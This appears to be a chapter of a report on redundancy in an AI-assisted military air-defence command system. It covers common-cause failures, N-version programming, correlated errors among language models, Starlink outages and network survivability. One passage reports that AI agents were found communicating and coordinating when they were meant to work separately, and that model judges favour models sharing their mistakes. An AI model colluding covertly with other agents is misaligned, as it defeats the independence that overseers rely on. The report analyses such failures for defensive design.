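For four nodes, the traffic is trivial on any modern network. Larger groups can combine messages, and later methods need far fewer. In the method Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov published in 1999, the number of messages grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. The delay is harder to reduce, because Lamport and colleagues cited a proof that any method guaranteed to tolerate f such faults needs f + 1 rounds in the worst case, and signatures do not change this.

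Each round can last as long as the time-out, the period a node waits before treating a message as missing. The time-out has to cover the slowest message from a working node plus any difference between the nodes' clocks. With a half-second time-out, two rounds take at most one second, which could fit within the 5 seconds the base allows for messages. With a 2-second time-out on a slow radio link, they could take 4 seconds. A shorter time-out would save time but might exclude a working node whose messages arrive late. The nodes also have to keep their clocks synchronised even though one of them may be faulty, which Lamport and colleagues said is as difficult as the original agreement problem.

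A system needs fewer nodes if the designer can assume that a broken node stops sending messages and never sends false ones. That assumption is reasonable for turning a camera, where being wrong loses a few seconds, but poor for launch orders, because an enemy who takes control of a node can keep it running and choose which false messages to send.

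## Finding faults that would disable every copy at once

Four nodes can agree on an order despite one faulty node, and seven can despite two, as long as the others work. No voting rule helps if a bad software update breaks all of them at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event disables several supposedly separate components or makes them produce wrong results. The base's figures for availability and wrong actions rest on the assumption that this never happens.

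A single software error disabled both guidance computers on the Ariane 5 rocket's first flight, in June 1996. One computer was active and the other was an identical standby. The standby would have helped if a chip had failed in the active computer, but both ran the same software. About 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, a number in that software grew too large for the space the programmers had given it. The standby computer shut down, the active one followed within a tenth of a second for the same reason, and the rocket swerved and destroyed itself.

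### The beta factor

Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, teaching material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, attributes a common-cause failure to a root cause and a coupling factor. If three nodes overheat because an air conditioner breaks, the broken air conditioner is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that all three nodes are in the same room. Installing a better air conditioner or moving some of the nodes to a second room would reduce the risk.

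The beta factor (β), which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, is the share of a component's failures in which all its copies fail too. If a component fails at rate λ, it fails together with its copies at rate βλ and alone at rate (1 − β)λ.

If beta is 10 percent for the base's nodes, shared faults account for 1 percentage point of each node's 10 percent unavailability, and the node's own faults account for roughly the other 9. The chance that all three nodes are down at once is then about 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.09³, or 1.07 percent. The base would have no working node for about 94 hours a year, compared with 9 hours if all faults were independent. The same division between shared and independent faults applies to the 1 percent of decisions in which a node wrongly orders action.

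| Measure for three nodes | No shared faults | Beta of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All three unavailable | 0.10% | 1.07% |
| At least two available | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| Wrong action, any one may act | 2.97% | 2.77% |
| Wrong action, two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| Wrong action, all three must agree | 0.0001% | 0.10% |

The strictest rule, "all three", is affected most, going from one wrong action in a million decisions to about one in a thousand. Moving from "two of three" to "all three" still prevents two or three wrong actions per 10,000 decisions, about as many as before. But no voting rule can remove the remaining errors, because in those cases all three nodes vote the same way.

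A fourth identical node would reduce the time with no working node from 1.07 to 1.01 percent. Without shared faults, it would have reduced that time tenfold. A hundred identical nodes could not bring it below 1 percent, because the shared faults would stop them all. Halving beta would cut it to 0.59 percent with no extra nodes, and a beta of 1 percent would cut it to 0.20 percent.

Most estimates of beta come from checklists. The one in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 has 37 questions and gives values between 0.5 and 5 percent for the computers that make a decision, and between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and for devices that carry out the decision. An older checklist, which Humphreys published in 1987, gives values from 0.1 to 30 percent and weights operating procedures most heavily. Experts chose its weights by judgement, and Rausand and Lundteigen call the scores in the IEC standard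 somewhat arbitrary. If a supplier quotes a beta of 2 percent, a buyer should ask for the completed checklist and any failure records behind it.

These ranges can be far too low for programming errors. Identical programs that receive identical data will make the same mistake every time, so beta for these errors is close to 100 percent. The model also assumes that a shared fault affects every copy, but in practice it may affect only two of three, which is still enough to decide the vote.

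### Redundancy that comes from difference

The usual remedy is diversity, or using components that differ in design, supplier or physical principle. *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) classifies military redundancy by whether the units are alike and whether the commander needs all of their outputs or only the best one.

| | Commander needs only the best output | Commander uses all the output |
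|---|---|---|
| Identical units | True redundancy: parallel communication lines | Expanded capacity: more armoured divisions |
| Different units | Mission overlap: nuclear bombers, submarines and land-based missiles | Portfolio diversification: fighters and anti-aircraft guns defending the same city |

The six supervisors who each review one of six simultaneous tracks are expanded capacity, though they may look redundant on a staffing chart. Removing one to cut costs leaves a track without a reviewer. Three nodes running the same program are true redundancy, which protects the base against a broken server but not against a mistake in the program.

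Separate organisations can produce similar designs. In the 1950s, the US Air Force and Army each developed a medium-range missile, Thor and Jupiter. A general described them as "about as alike as the Ford and the Chevrolet". Blanken and Lepore cite them as an example of duplication driven by each service's wish to expand.

### Twenty-seven programs for one launch decision

N-version programming is meant to make software more reliable through diversity. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system chooses a result by voting on the programs' outputs. The gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson describe their 1984 test of this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

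An aerospace company had supplied the problem, which was close to the one facing the air base. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

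Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave correct results in 99 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so that their individual failure rates would predict if the programs failed independently. Exactly two programs failed in 551 of those cases, three in 343, and eight in two.

Some pairs were nearly useless as checks on each other. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one of the Irvine programs failed in all of those cases. If the base had chosen those two and a third program that often failed with them, a two-of-three vote would have been wrong at least 325 times in the million cases, compared with about 3 if the programs failed independently. That would have been an unlucky choice, but a buyer who assumed independence would have had no reason to look for it.

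The programmers were more likely to share misunderstandings than typing errors. Four assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, but rounding makes this fail in borderline cases. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Even the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others.

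Programs also failed together because of faults that looked unrelated. Some inputs were difficult to handle, and different programmers mishandled them in different parts of their code. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) proposed a formal model of this and concluded that minor changes in how the teams worked would not greatly reduce such failures.

### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, objected that the students' process was too casual to qualify. He and his former students also criticised the limited testing, the small program and the six-page specification. Their own project produced six versions in six languages from a 64-page specification. Among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

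Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the thing to count was how often programs failed on the same input, not how many identical faults they shared. Such failures can make a vote go wrong even when their causes differ, and the Los Angeles project had not published that measurement. They argued that the long specification had dictated algorithms and intermediate results, leaving the programmers less room to differ. They also pointed to a later NASA project with 20 programs. One of their critics took part in it, and its results also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently.

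The reply is more convincing than the criticism on the question of independence, but it doesn't show that diversity is worthless. In the 1984 experiment, an average program failed about 700 times per million cases, while a majority of three failed about 40 times, so voting cut failures by a factor of about 17. If the failures had been independent, the majority would have failed only about once. Both sides relied mainly on students and small programs, so neither can say what professional teams would achieve on a large command system.

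Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot show that software versions fail independently at the reliability life-critical systems need. American aviation regulators, for instance, define "extremely improbable" as no more than one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of operation. A supplier who claims this reliability because three versions vote must be assuming that the versions fail independently.

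Diversity works better when the system has a safe response to disagreement. The Airbus A310 used two different programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if the programs disagreed, because the crew could land without it. A Swedish railway turned its signals red when its programs disagreed. An air base under attack has no such safe response, because holding fire may be as disastrous as firing. Its programs need to identify the right answer as well as detect that something is wrong.

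### When language models make the same mistake

Price used to be the main obstacle to N-version programming, because five versions cost about five times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) describes renewed interest in the method now that language models write code cheaply. A team could have five models write the node software overnight, or run a different model in each node. How well either plan works still depends on how often the models fail together.

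*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a test in which models screened job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would match only a third of the time. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company or with the same architecture. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different companies and architectures.

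*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure, which corrects for the fact that accurate models often agree because they are both right. It also found that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble its own. If a commander asks one model to grade another's plan, the grade may therefore be too high when the two models make similar mistakes.

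The 60 percent figure covers only cases in which both models are wrong, so the share of the first model's errors that a second one misses is usually lower. Suppose a model mislabels 1,000 objects, and a second model is wrong about half of them. If the two choose the same wrong label in 60 percent of those cases, 300 errors will pass as confirmed identifications. If the second model were wrong about only a tenth of the objects and chose the same wrong label for a third of those, 33 would pass. The base needs to measure both rates on its own radar tracks and images, because exam questions are a poor substitute and these studies tested models that are now more than a year old.

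Disagreement between models is still a good reason to look again, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests. A better second check may be something simpler that fails for other reasons, such as a rule that no airliner flies at three times the speed of sound, or a person comparing the track with filed flight plans. Using a weaker model just because it is different may not be worthwhile, since it will also raise more false objections.

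Using several models may also add less variety to proposed plans than expected. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) found that different models often gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions with many good answers, so three models could propose the same course of action in different words. Investigators have also found AI agents communicating and coordinating when they were supposed to work separately, so a test should confirm that the agents stay separate while the system is running.

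### How extra protection can backfire

People can share faults too. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan described three ways that adding guards to nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks could make the sites less secure.

One such fault comes from the extra unit itself. A second aircraft engine helps if the other stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Similarly, an extra guard may be an insider who helps the attackers. If each guard has a 1 percent chance of being an insider, a force of five has about a 5 percent chance of containing at least one, and a force of 20 has about an 18 percent chance.

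People may also rely on each other. A guard who knows that four others are watching may watch less carefully, which Sagan called social shirking. At the base, the officer may skip her check because three nodes have voted, and the software team may tolerate a known weakness because it expects the officer to check. Finally, added protection can make managers overconfident, and they may take on more dangerous work until they have used up the extra safety. For example, a commander who gets a third node might assign each supervisor more tracks.

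Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards are not interchangeable parts, and added that rushed hiring can weaken background checks and longer hours can tire existing guards. But he showed that Sagan's illustration of shirking depended heavily on the assumption that each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, starting from 75 percent for a single guard. The table compares this assumption with two milder ones, treating an attack as successful only if every guard separately fails to stop it.

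| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | 99.8% |

In Sagan's version, adding a sixth guard is disastrous, while in the mildest version it does almost no harm. Bunn noted that there was no public data to establish which curve was right. He also gave reasons why each guard might perform better in a larger force. Guards may run away if they expect to lose, so a larger force may be more willing to stand and fight. A larger force can also require two people for every critical task, and 20 guards facing three attackers could survive having one traitor among them, whereas five might not.

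In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's three ideas in a computer simulation and found support for two. The simulated site starts with eight guards and needs ten, so its managers hire more whenever security seems too low. With infiltration by insiders, security rose and then fell before reaching the target. Neither shirking nor overconfidence caused a decline by itself. Shirking wasted guards and made the damage from insiders worse, while overconfidence led managers to open more risky facilities until the site was vulnerable to infiltration.

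The result for insiders depends on numbers that nobody measured. In Ghaffarzadegan's equations, the managers can properly supervise ten guards. The chance that a guard is an infiltrator increases tenfold when the force grows from 11 to 12, and the expected infiltration among 12 guards is enough to more than double the attackers' strength. These assumptions make a collapse unsurprising. The more useful finding is that security recovered when managers expanded supervision along with the force. For the base, that would mean adding maintenance, testing and training with each new node.

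Bunn recommended collecting data from exercises, which already pitted guards against mock attackers with harmless weapons. An assessor could test console crews in the same way, running identical simulated raids with one, two and three officers and counting the errors each crew catches. Someone outside the unit should design the exercise, because few crews will volunteer evidence that their members rely on each other too much.

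### One faulty centre and 50 missiles

A faulty component can also stop its backups from working. Before the October 2010 failure at Warren Air Force Base, the five launch control centres took turns querying each of their 50 missiles over shared lines.

According to the engineers' early account, which Marc Ambinder reported in *The Atlantic* that month, one centre's computer began sending its queries out of turn. Its signals interfered with those of the other centres, and more and more missiles reported errors. The crews eventually took all five centres offline, then restarted all but the suspect one, one at a time. Investigators later traced the fault to the badly seated circuit card. The other four centres were working properly, but they could not use lines that the faulty one was disrupting.

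Engineers call a component that transmits when it should be silent a "babbling idiot". It does more harm than a dead component, and the usual calculation for parallel components doesn't account for this fault. If all three of the base's nodes use one network, node 1 could flood it with messages and keep sensor reports from reaching nodes 2 and 3. One protection is a small separate device that connects each node to the network only during that node's assigned time. The device needs its own clock and power, or the fault that makes the node babble could disable the device too.

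The base also needs a way to disconnect a node within 25 seconds. As with switching to a standby node, a longer delay would leave the officer too little time for her review. A tester can measure the recovery time by having one node transmit constantly during a drill.

### The supplier as a component

A supplier can drop out even when its software works. Early in 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's language model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The company argued that current models were not reliable enough to fire weapons without a person and that surveillance on that scale threatened basic liberties. Pentagon officials said they did not intend to use the model in either way, but argued that the law set the limits and that a private company should not be able to veto military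 operations.

On 27 February Hegseth said he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that companies doing business with the military had to stop doing business with Anthropic. Rozouvan and Barton (2026), in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*, reported that he allowed up to six months for the transition. On 20 March Colonel Arlon Smith, director of the Marine Corps' Project Dynamis, told them that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven. Reuters reported that month that parts of Maven relied on prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. Replacing the model would therefore mean rebuilding and retesting those too.

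Anthropic challenged the designation in court. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked it, along with the wider order that agencies stop using the company's products. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law while it considered the case. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither decided whether the government had acted lawfully. The conflicting orders meant that a programme office could not tell which supplier it would be allowed to use in six months.

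In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But press reports in early 2026 described Claude as the only one of their models then available on classified networks, so Maven had no ready substitute for it. xAI reached an agreement for classified use shortly before the break, and OpenAI announced one within hours of Hegseth's order. OpenAI said its agreement also contained limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, so a similar dispute could arise with another supplier.

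Having several suppliers helps only if the system can run after losing any one of them. A ban on one company's model stops all three of the base's nodes if they all use it, but only one node if each uses a different company's model. The remaining two can still vote, but both would be available about 81 percent of the time, compared with 97.2 percent for at least two of three, so the base would need a tested replacement fairly soon. If all three companies rent computers from the same cloud provider, that provider becomes the single point of failure.

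### What to audit

The audit should trace what each node depends on, including things that belong to other organisations. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers at unrelated organisations, including airlines and hospitals. Two radios from different manufacturers can also depend on the same satellite network, as military users of Starlink have found.

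| Shared item | What to ask | Test at the base |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Do the nodes run the same program, code library or operating system, and do they update together? | Update one node and compare it with the others for a week before updating the next |
| Model | How often do the models make the same mistake? | Run them all on the recorded tracks that each one got wrong |
| Training data | Did the models learn from the same images, simulations or labels? | Show them an aircraft or decoy that the shared data leaves out |
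| Cloud | Do the nodes, their backups or the login service depend on one provider? | Cut the outside connection and see which nodes can still classify an object |
| Power | Do the nodes share a cable, generator, fuel tank or cooling unit? | Switch off the main supply for long enough to reveal overheating |
| Timing | Do the nodes take their time from one source? | Give one node the wrong time, then remove the satellite signal from all three |
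| Supplier | Could one company, licence or government order stop several nodes? | Replace one supplier's product in a trial and record how long retesting takes |
| People | Do the same people install, repair and approve every node? | Plant a harmless error in one node's settings and see whether a second technician finds it |

For each row, the assessor should record which nodes would stop and which would keep running but give wrong answers. If one event in the "Power" row stops all three nodes, the base has a single point of failure no matter how many servers it has. One inexpensive remedy is to update the nodes on different days, though they must still understand each other's messages while their versions differ.

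The base can then begin to replace its assumed beta with a measured one. If technicians log 40 node failures and 3 of them also disabled the other nodes, the estimated beta is 7.5 percent. With so few failures, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 20 percent, so the calculations should use a value near the top of that range until more failures have been logged.

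## Keeping command working when links and headquarters are lost

Nodes that share no faults can all still become useless if an enemy cuts the links between them or destroys the headquarters that directs them. A failure log is a poor guide to this risk, because an attacker chooses which link to cut and can wait until the base needs it most. The designer has to decide how to keep the network connected and what each part should do when it is on its own.

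### How an enemy attacks a command system

Missiles and attack drones can now reach a headquarters far behind the front line, and the battlefield has so many sensors that a large headquarters is hard to hide. In *Supporting Command and Control for Land Forces on a Data-Rich Battlefield*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, Watling (2023) noted that brigade headquarters swelled during the "War on Terror", when the enemy had few weapons that could reach them.

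Jamming is likely to be patchy. Watling argues that nobody can block all radio over a wide area for long, because jammers are highly vulnerable to attack. He expects constant interruptions to parts of the radio spectrum instead. Units will also switch off their radios to hide. When a headquarters hears nothing from a battery, the radio may therefore be jammed, the crew may be dead, or the crew may have switched the radio off to avoid being found.

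Cyberattacks continue in peacetime because intruders need time to get into a network before a war starts. Watling expects some to succeed, but he compares armed forces with banks, which still function despite constant break-ins. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the air base has 120 seconds to act, while a bank can refund a stolen payment the next day.

Chinese military writers combine these methods in what they call system destruction warfare. They see a modern force as a set of connected parts, and argue that an attacker can defeat it by breaking the links between them, without destroying most of its troops. In a 2018 study of Chinese texts for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Jeffrey Engstrom listed four kinds of target: the flow of information, essential functions such as command and reconnaissance, the physical sites that perform them, and the timing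 of operations. The Chinese officers who noted that Maven stores classified data in one place were looking for this kind of weakness.

These texts are good evidence of what Chinese officers intend but weak evidence of what they could achieve against a working network. American planners have also long targeted enemy command systems. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer cite the Chinese threat as a reason for smaller staffs that rely on AI agents, with officers ready to take over if the networks fail. But a smaller staff would have fewer people available to take over. Strohmeyer works for the company Scale AI, and the Pentagon's AI office supported the study.

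### Baran's network of 324 stations

Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, studied how several hundred communications stations could keep communicating after a nuclear attack. In *On Distributed Communications*, Baran (1964) compared three layouts. In a centralised network, every station connects to one centre, so destroying the centre cuts off all communication between them. A decentralised network has several local centres joined together, so an enemy has to destroy a few sites instead of one. In a distributed network, each station connects to several neighbours, like the knots in a fishing net, and messages can travel around destroyed stations.

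Baran described the number of links in a network by its redundancy level. A network with the fewest links that can join all its stations has level 1, and one with twice as many has level 2. Joining 324 stations takes at least 323 links, so level 3 needs about 970.

The air base has three sensors and three nodes, for a total of six stations. The layout in which everything passes through node 1 uses five links, the minimum, and so has level 1. Connecting every sensor to every node takes nine links and raises the level to 1.8. Adding links between the nodes brings the total to twelve links and the level to 2.4.

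Baran simulated attacks on a grid of 18 by 18 stations, varying each station's chance of destruction. After each attack, he counted the surviving stations in the largest connected group and treated smaller groups as lost.

At about level 3, the network withstood very heavy attacks with almost no extra loss from broken communications. If an attack destroyed half of the stations, nearly all the others could still communicate with each other. Levels above three or four added little. When every station was working, links that were down half the time caused little harm. A buyer may therefore do better with many cheap links than with a few excellent ones.

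However, the network held up only until the attack reached a certain strength, then fell apart quickly. An exercise in which losing a quarter of the stations has little effect therefore doesn't show that the network would survive losing half. The results also come from a large grid, so planners can't rely on the same averages for a base with six stations.

### What perfect switching assumes

Baran's results assume perfect switching, meaning that if any path survives between two stations, their messages will get through. He called this an upper limit on performance. For comparison, he simulated a network in which each pair of stations had three separate paths chosen in advance. This network lost much more of its capacity, even when the stations and links were only slightly unreliable.

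To see why, suppose a message must cross several stages, with three links available at each stage, and each link works 80 percent of the time. With fixed paths, the message gets through only if every link on at least one path works. With perfect switching, a relay can pass the message to a neighbouring path, so it needs only one working link at each stage. The table assumes that the relays and the connections between neighbouring relays never fail.

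| Stages to cross | Three fixed paths | Switching at every relay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 69.6% | 96.1% |

Fixed paths work well enough for a short link between a sensor and a nearby node, but they work poorly for a chain of relays across a country.

Baran proposed a way to approach perfect switching without a central controller, which would itself have been a target. Each message carries a counter that goes up by one at every relay. A station uses the counters on incoming traffic to determine which of its links gives the shortest route to each sender. It sends replies over that link, or over the next best one if the first is busy or destroyed. In a simulation of 49 stations that started with no information about each other, the network found efficient routes within half a second.

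Real equipment can take longer to find a new route. A network that took 30 seconds to recover from a broken link would exceed the officer's 25 spare seconds. A supplier who claims that a network "heals itself" should state how long recovery takes under load.

### Three links that may really be two

Links can share faults, just as nodes can. Baran (1962) wrote in *On Distributed Communications Networks* that adding elements can raise reliability exponentially, but only if disturbances affect each element independently.

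Suppose a unit has three independent links to its headquarters, each working 80 percent of the time. All three are down together 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent of the time, an average of about 12 minutes a day. If two of the links depend on the same provider's software and always fail together, the unit effectively has only two links. It is then out of contact 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time, or about 58 minutes a day.

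The 96 percent figure is the worst case. If the two links shared only half of their downtime, the unit would be connected about 97.8 percent of the time. But the average doesn't show how long each outage lasts. Fifty-eight minutes of downtime might do no harm if it were scattered a few seconds at a time, while a single outage of that length during a raid could be disastrous.

### The Starlink outages of 2025

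Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, would be hard for an enemy to destroy because it has thousands of satellites. But on 24 July 2025, a failure in the company's internal software disconnected tens of thousands of users around the world. *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*, by Hunder for Reuters, reported that Ukrainian units lost the service for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said it was down across the entire front.

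Brovdi's account suggests that some fighting continued, though with less information. His crews flew combat missions without video and used strike drones for reconnaissance. But the founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects video from thousands of drone crews, said that without the internet the ability to fight was "practically gone", and he called for local systems that don't need it.

A shorter outage on 15 September 2025 also affected the whole front, and service began to return after about half an hour. SpaceX does not seem to have published a detailed explanation of the cause.

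American forces had a similar problem during a test that August. According to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters investigation, a global Starlink outage left two dozen unmanned Navy boats drifting off California for almost an hour. Their operators could not reach them, and the Navy halted the test.

A Navy safety report had already described a different weakness in April 2025. Starlink had struggled to carry enough data to control several boats and flying drones at once. The report also attributed the problems to radios and a network system from two other companies. A link that works well with one vehicle may fail when twenty share it, and the most equipment will be transmitting during a raid.

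Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research group, told Reuters that Starlink's benefits outweighed the risk because it was cheap and available almost everywhere. Those are strong reasons to use Starlink, but not to go without a second link.

### When the provider cuts the link on purpose

Russian forces had acquired Starlink terminals through intermediaries and mounted some on drones. According to The Insider's *No connection*, Ukraine responded by 31 January 2026 with a block on signals to terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour. Two days later its defence minister announced that only terminals on an approved list would keep service.

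SpaceX began enforcing the list on 4 February. In Rzeczpospolita's *Tak rosyjscy żołnierze narzekali na wyłączenie Starlinków*, a Ukrainian drone operator described a sharp fall in Russian shelling and drone attacks that day. The effects varied along the front. In Dagens' *Starlink Blackout Throws Russian Units Into Chaos Across the Front*, one officer said Russian units in his area were completely cut off, while another commander expected only a few weeks of relief. Some Ukrainian soldiers also had trouble because they had not registered their terminals.

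Ukraine retook about 200 square kilometres in the following days. The timing suggests the cut-off helped, but doesn't show how much. Russian soldiers on an intercepted recording also complained about losing what seems to have been the messaging service Telegram, so they had lost more than Starlink. The Insider expected them to fall back on cables and old-fashioned telephone lines. RBC-Ukraine's *Starlink outage exposes US military's reliance on satellite comms* (2026) described the Russian substitutes as less effective but gave no measurements.

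In Euromaidan Press' *Starlink crackdown cripples Russians*, an American engineer serving with Ukraine's Azov forces warned that Ukrainian units might soon lose Starlink too. He argued that they used it by habit where fibre-optic cable or a local wireless network would be simple and cheap.

His warning proved right in October. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) explains that Ukrainian drones had escaped the earlier speed limit because they had access to Starshield, SpaceX's military service. On 14 October, Ukraine's military command reported that these drones were losing their connections above about 160 kilometres an hour. Accounts of the next few days conflict. Meduza reported that the threshold fell to 60 to 80 kilometres an hour on 15 October before rising again, while Ukrainian defence ministry sources said the same day that service was back. According to The Indian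 Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability*, the ministry said on 24 October that both Starlink and Starshield worked above 400 kilometres an hour.

The cap returned in November. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that interceptor drones could no longer catch Russian jet-powered drones, so some strikes had got through, according to Digi24's *Starlink se confruntă din nou cu restricții în Ucraina*. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) cites two soldiers who said the cap was still in place in mid-November. Zelensky said SpaceX had denied any restriction and blamed a technical problem, but he did not believe this explanation.

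It is also unclear who was responsible for the October cap. SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, said the US government controlled Starshield and decided its limits. Officials told Reuters that the instruction came from the White House, according to UA.News' *Streeting says Ukraine’s access to Starlink has been restored*. An unnamed senior American official denied this to Axios, according to ČT24's *Systém Starshield na Ukrajině opět plně funguje, píší média*.

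The result matters more to a designer than the dispute over who was responsible. Some Starshield services use Starlink's satellites, so a Starshield link and a Starlink link can resemble the paired links in the 96 percent example. The table shows which backup would help a fixed site that normally uses one Starlink terminal.

| Cause of the loss | A second Starlink terminal | A different satellite company | A buried fibre cable |
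|---|---|---|---|
| Broken terminal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failure in the provider's software | No | Yes | Yes |
| Order from the provider's government | No | Only if that government doesn't control it too | Yes, if the cable stays within friendly territory |
| Local jamming | Perhaps, if it is far enough away | Perhaps, if it uses other frequencies | Yes |
| Shell or digger cuts the ground | Yes | Yes | No |

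A fast interceptor drone cannot use a cable, so it needs either a radio link or the ability to finish its task alone. Tests should also use equipment moving at its real speed, because a stationary terminal would have passed throughout October.

### Losing performance step by step

Some links will fail whatever the designer does, so the system needs graceful degradation, meaning that it loses performance step by step as parts fail instead of stopping at once. *Graceful Degradation* (Czarnecki and Chamberlain, 2013) applies the idea to equipment, procedures and the people who use them.

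The main example is the American cruiser USS San Francisco, which fought a Japanese force off Guadalcanal on the night of 13 November 1942. The ship took 45 hits. One struck the bridge, and the senior surviving officer moved command to a second post near the stern. A shell disabled that post too, so command returned to the bridge, which the enemy then hit again. The commander still regained control of the engines and steering without electronic communications, and the gun crews aimed and fired under local control.

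The second command post gave the ship a backup, but when both posts were out, the guns kept firing because their crews could work alone. The crews had the guns, sights and ammunition with them. A modern launcher that receives all its target data from a distant computer can't operate alone in this way.

Local computing restores some of this independence. Each node at the base would hold its own copy of the identification software, the database of known aircraft and the day's flight plans. Sensors would also analyse their own data and send only the result. Watling points out that a detection can be a tiny message with a location, a type of object and a time, which can pass over a link too weak to carry video.

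Local copies go out of date. An airliner at 900 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres in a minute, so a position from a minute ago is nearly useless for identifying a nearby object. A flight plan from an hour ago still shows which routes to expect, but not that a pilot has since diverted around a storm. Watling therefore wants users to know at once whether the data they see is current. A frozen screen that looks normal is more dangerous than a blank one because the officer will keep trusting it.

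The specification can list in advance what the system does as links fail. When all links work, the base uses every source to identify objects. If it loses its outside connection, it uses stored flight plans and labels each with its age. If the nodes also lose contact with each other, each one reports only what its own sensors detect. The officer should know which of these conditions applies, and the crew should have practised each one. The Army's Next Generation Command and Control system will need an equivalent list.

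### Several networks instead of one

Watling recommends at least three networks, although the Pentagon's plan to connect any sensor to any weapon might suggest one large one. The traffic differs too much to share a single network. A missile track is useless after a few seconds, but an order to move supplies tomorrow can wait an hour. On shared links, a large planning document can delay the track.

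| Network | What it carries | Delay it can tolerate | What happens when a link breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Positions of nearby friendly and enemy units | Medium | Every radio relays for the others, so messages go around the gap |
| Fire control | Target tracks and firing instructions | Low | Software chooses the fastest path left, whether by radio, laser, aircraft relay or satellite |
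| Command | Orders, plans and supply reports | High | Messages wait in a shared store until the recipient reconnects |

The networks need common data formats so that an urgent detection can pass from one to another. Relaying messages for the whole group drains a radio's battery and becomes less reliable as the group grows. The crew must also be able to remove a captured radio from the network.

The command network is hard to disrupt with short bursts of jamming because sender and recipient don't have to be connected at the same moment. But Watling's design relies mainly on satellites to reach the shared store, and in 2023 he cited Ukraine's use of Starlink as evidence that the approach was robust. The later outages and speed caps weaken that evidence, but the case for separate networks still holds if they don't all depend on the same satellites.

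Watling also objects to the usual military practice of ranking four means of communication (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency) and moving down the list as each fails. An enemy can learn the order and prepare for the next step. Watling would instead have software use whatever path is available.

### Dispersed headquarters

One missile can't destroy a whole headquarters if its parts are in different places. Watling imagines an intelligence team in underground car parks, a planning team somewhere else, and the commander moving in two or three vehicles. He would connect a headquarters by fibre cable to transmitters some distance away, so that an enemy who traced the signals would find an antenna instead of the staff.

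Dispersal creates new single points of failure. If a computer link fails in an ordinary headquarters, one officer can walk across the room to another, but teams in different towns depend entirely on the network. If a commander needs answers from three teams, each with its own connection that works 99.2 percent of the time, all three are available 97.6 percent of the time. At 96 percent each, the figure drops to 88.5 percent.

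A connection can also isolate people by being slow, even if it never fails. A commander who has to wait for the intelligence team to reply may stop asking and guess. The team then gets no questions and assumes nobody needs its help. Watling suggests training teams to offer help before they are asked.

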